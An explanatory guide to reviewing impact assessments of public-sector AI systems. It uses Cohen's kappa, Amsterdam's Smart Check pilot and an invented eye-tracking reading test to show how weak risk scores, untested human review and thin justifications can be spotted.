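The teams give the same rating to 26 of the 40 impacts, or 65%. But both rate most impacts "medium", so they would often agree even if they assigned their ratings at random in the same proportions. Expected chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.425, or 17 of the 40 impacts.

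Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

(0.65 − 0.425) ÷ (1 − 0.425) = 0.39

The teams achieved only 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A regulator would also want to know which ratings they disagreed on, because fourteen disagreements between "low" and "medium" would matter much less than a few between "medium" and "very high", especially if the organisation's rules forbid anything rated "very high".

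Low agreement between teams shows that the rating depends heavily on who does the work, so a reviewer shouldn't accept a threshold that uses a single team's scores to decide whether a project goes ahead. High agreement is less informative, because teams can agree and still be wrong. None of the teams that FRA interviewed in education thought of the right to education, so they would have agreed about it.

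### What the form would have shown in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a welfare model that the city scrapped after a pilot, shows the limits of reviewing a system on paper. An assessment written just before the pilot could truthfully have listed the bias tests, the correction and the human check of flagged applications, but would still have missed the bias that appeared in live use.

The following figures are invented, but they show how a correction can fail. A city tests its revised model on old cases, where it wrongly flags 5% of women and 5% of men. It then tries the model on 1,200 new applicants:

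| | Wrongly flagged women | Wrongly flagged men |
|---|---|---|
| Revised model on old cases | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Revised model on new applications | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

This could happen for ordinary reasons. The old cases may include only people whom investigators already suspected, whereas new applications come from everyone. Applicants' circumstances may also have changed since the city collected the old data. Someone who read only the first row would not see either problem.

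The number of people matters as well as the percentages. With 600 women and 600 men, a gap of five percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a pilot with 60 of each, the same percentages would mean six women and three men, too few to support a firm conclusion. A city could then truthfully report "no significant difference" only because its pilot was too small to detect one.

A reviewer should therefore ask for each group's results before the correction, after it and in live use, with the number of people behind every percentage. If the deployer hasn't run a pilot yet, the form should record that the correction's effect on real cases is unknown. Amsterdam's decision to stop also deserves credit, because treating every cancelled project as a failure gives organisations a reason not to test their systems properly.

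### Signs of a weak risk score

The remaining checks are easiest to follow on one invented form. A school authority wants software that tests the reading of 6,000 seven-year-olds by tracking their eye movements. Schools will move the weakest readers to separate classes with easier texts. FRA's interviewees discussed real software of this kind and said it works less well for children who have dyslexia or are partially sighted. One deployer acknowledged it might underrate children who speak another language at home, and had asked the provider to change the texts.

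| Entry on the form | What is wrong with it | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| "Likelihood of error: low" | It doesn't name an event, a group or a period | The number of pupils wrongly moved in a year, with separate figures for pupils with dyslexia, poor sight or another home language |
| "Other rights: not affected" | Moving a child to an easier class affects her education | The reason for excluding each right on FRA's list for education |
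| "The software doesn't use ethnic origin, so it can't discriminate" | Other data may reveal a pupil's background | Error rates for each group, and a test for hidden clues |
| "Teachers review every result. Residual risk: low" | Nobody has tested whether teachers notice mistakes | The results of a test with planted errors |
| "No complaints during the trial" | Parents may not know about the software or how to object | The letter to parents, the complaints procedure and the number of corrected results |
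| "Severity revised from high to medium" | Someone may have looked for a lower score | Both versions, the date of the change and the new evidence |

The first request could change the whole assessment. Suppose the software wrongly places 120 of the 6,000 pupils (2%) in an easier class. If 66 of them are among the 600 pupils who speak another language at home, the error rate is 11% for that group and 1% for everyone else.

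An expert whom FRA interviewed described checking recruitment data by removing gender from candidates' profiles and then trying to predict it from what is left. If this works, the profiles still contain proxies, meaning data that look neutral but are closely linked to a protected trait. The school authority could do the same with home language. The reviewer would need the error rates too, because a successful prediction doesn't prove that the software treats those pupils worse. The expert also warned that correcting one bias can create or increase another, for example among women from a migrant background. The authority should therefore repeat the test for all groups after every correction.

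The entry about teachers describes what is probably the most common kind of weak safeguard. The authority may cite the share of results that teachers changed, but a figure of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that the teachers aren't looking. A better test is to mix 50 mock results, each with a known mistake, in with correct ones and count how many mistakes the teachers notice.

If the teachers notice 20 of the 50 planted errors, the best estimate is that they catch 40% of errors, so 72 of the 120 wrongly placed pupils would still end up in the wrong class. With only 50 results, the true share could plausibly be between about 28% and 54%, which would leave between 55 and 87 pupils in the wrong class. The estimate also assumes that real mistakes are as easy to notice as planted ones. It is rough, but it's much better evidence than the claim that "teachers review every result",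 and it gives the authority a reason to improve the review before claiming a lower risk.

### Signs of a weak justification

The authority may also use the same form to argue that the software is necessary and proportionate. To check this argument, the reviewer mostly looks for comparisons that the authority should have made.

| Entry on the form | What is wrong with it | What the reviewer should request |
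|---|---|---|
| "Legal basis: the Education Act" | A general duty to teach reading may not allow schools to record children's eye movements | The exact provision, and legal advice on whether it covers this recording |
| "Aim: to introduce objective, AI-supported testing" | The aim describes the software | Figures on how many weak readers schools now overlook |
| "The supplier reports 95% accuracy" | The supplier may have tested other children | Results from local pupils, with both kinds of error |
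| "Testing by teachers would take too long" | Nobody has measured the alternative | The time it takes and the errors teachers make |
| "The software needs a camera" | A milder version may work | Results of the same reading test without eye tracking |
| "The benefits outweigh the risks" | It doesn't identify the benefits or who bears the harm | A comparison with the best milder option, including what each would cost pupils |

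The reviewer can easily check the claim that testing by teachers would take "too long". If a teacher needs ten minutes per child, testing 6,000 children takes 1,000 hours, or three hours and 20 minutes a year for each of 300 teachers. The authority may still have a good argument that teachers can't spare the time, but it has to make that argument. The reviewer can also compare these hours with the time teachers would spend checking the software's results.

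The authority needs a trial to compare the accuracy of the two tests. It could have 300 pupils take both, which would use about 50 hours of teachers' time, and then have a reading specialist assess each child without seeing either result. If the teachers' test places as many pupils correctly as the software does, the authority has a milder and equally effective alternative, and eye tracking fails the necessity step. If the software does better, the authority can state the difference on the form and weigh it against the recording of 6,000 children.

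Sometimes a deployer replies that the evidence doesn't exist. If the evidence was meant to support a risk score, the reviewer should have the entry changed from "low" to "unknown", which at least prevents anyone from adding it to the other scores. Missing evidence for the justification counts against the deployer. The school authority could collect the missing figures by running the software for a term without letting the results affect any child. But even this trial would record children's eye movements, so the authority would first have to show that it has a legal basis and is using no more pupils than it needs.
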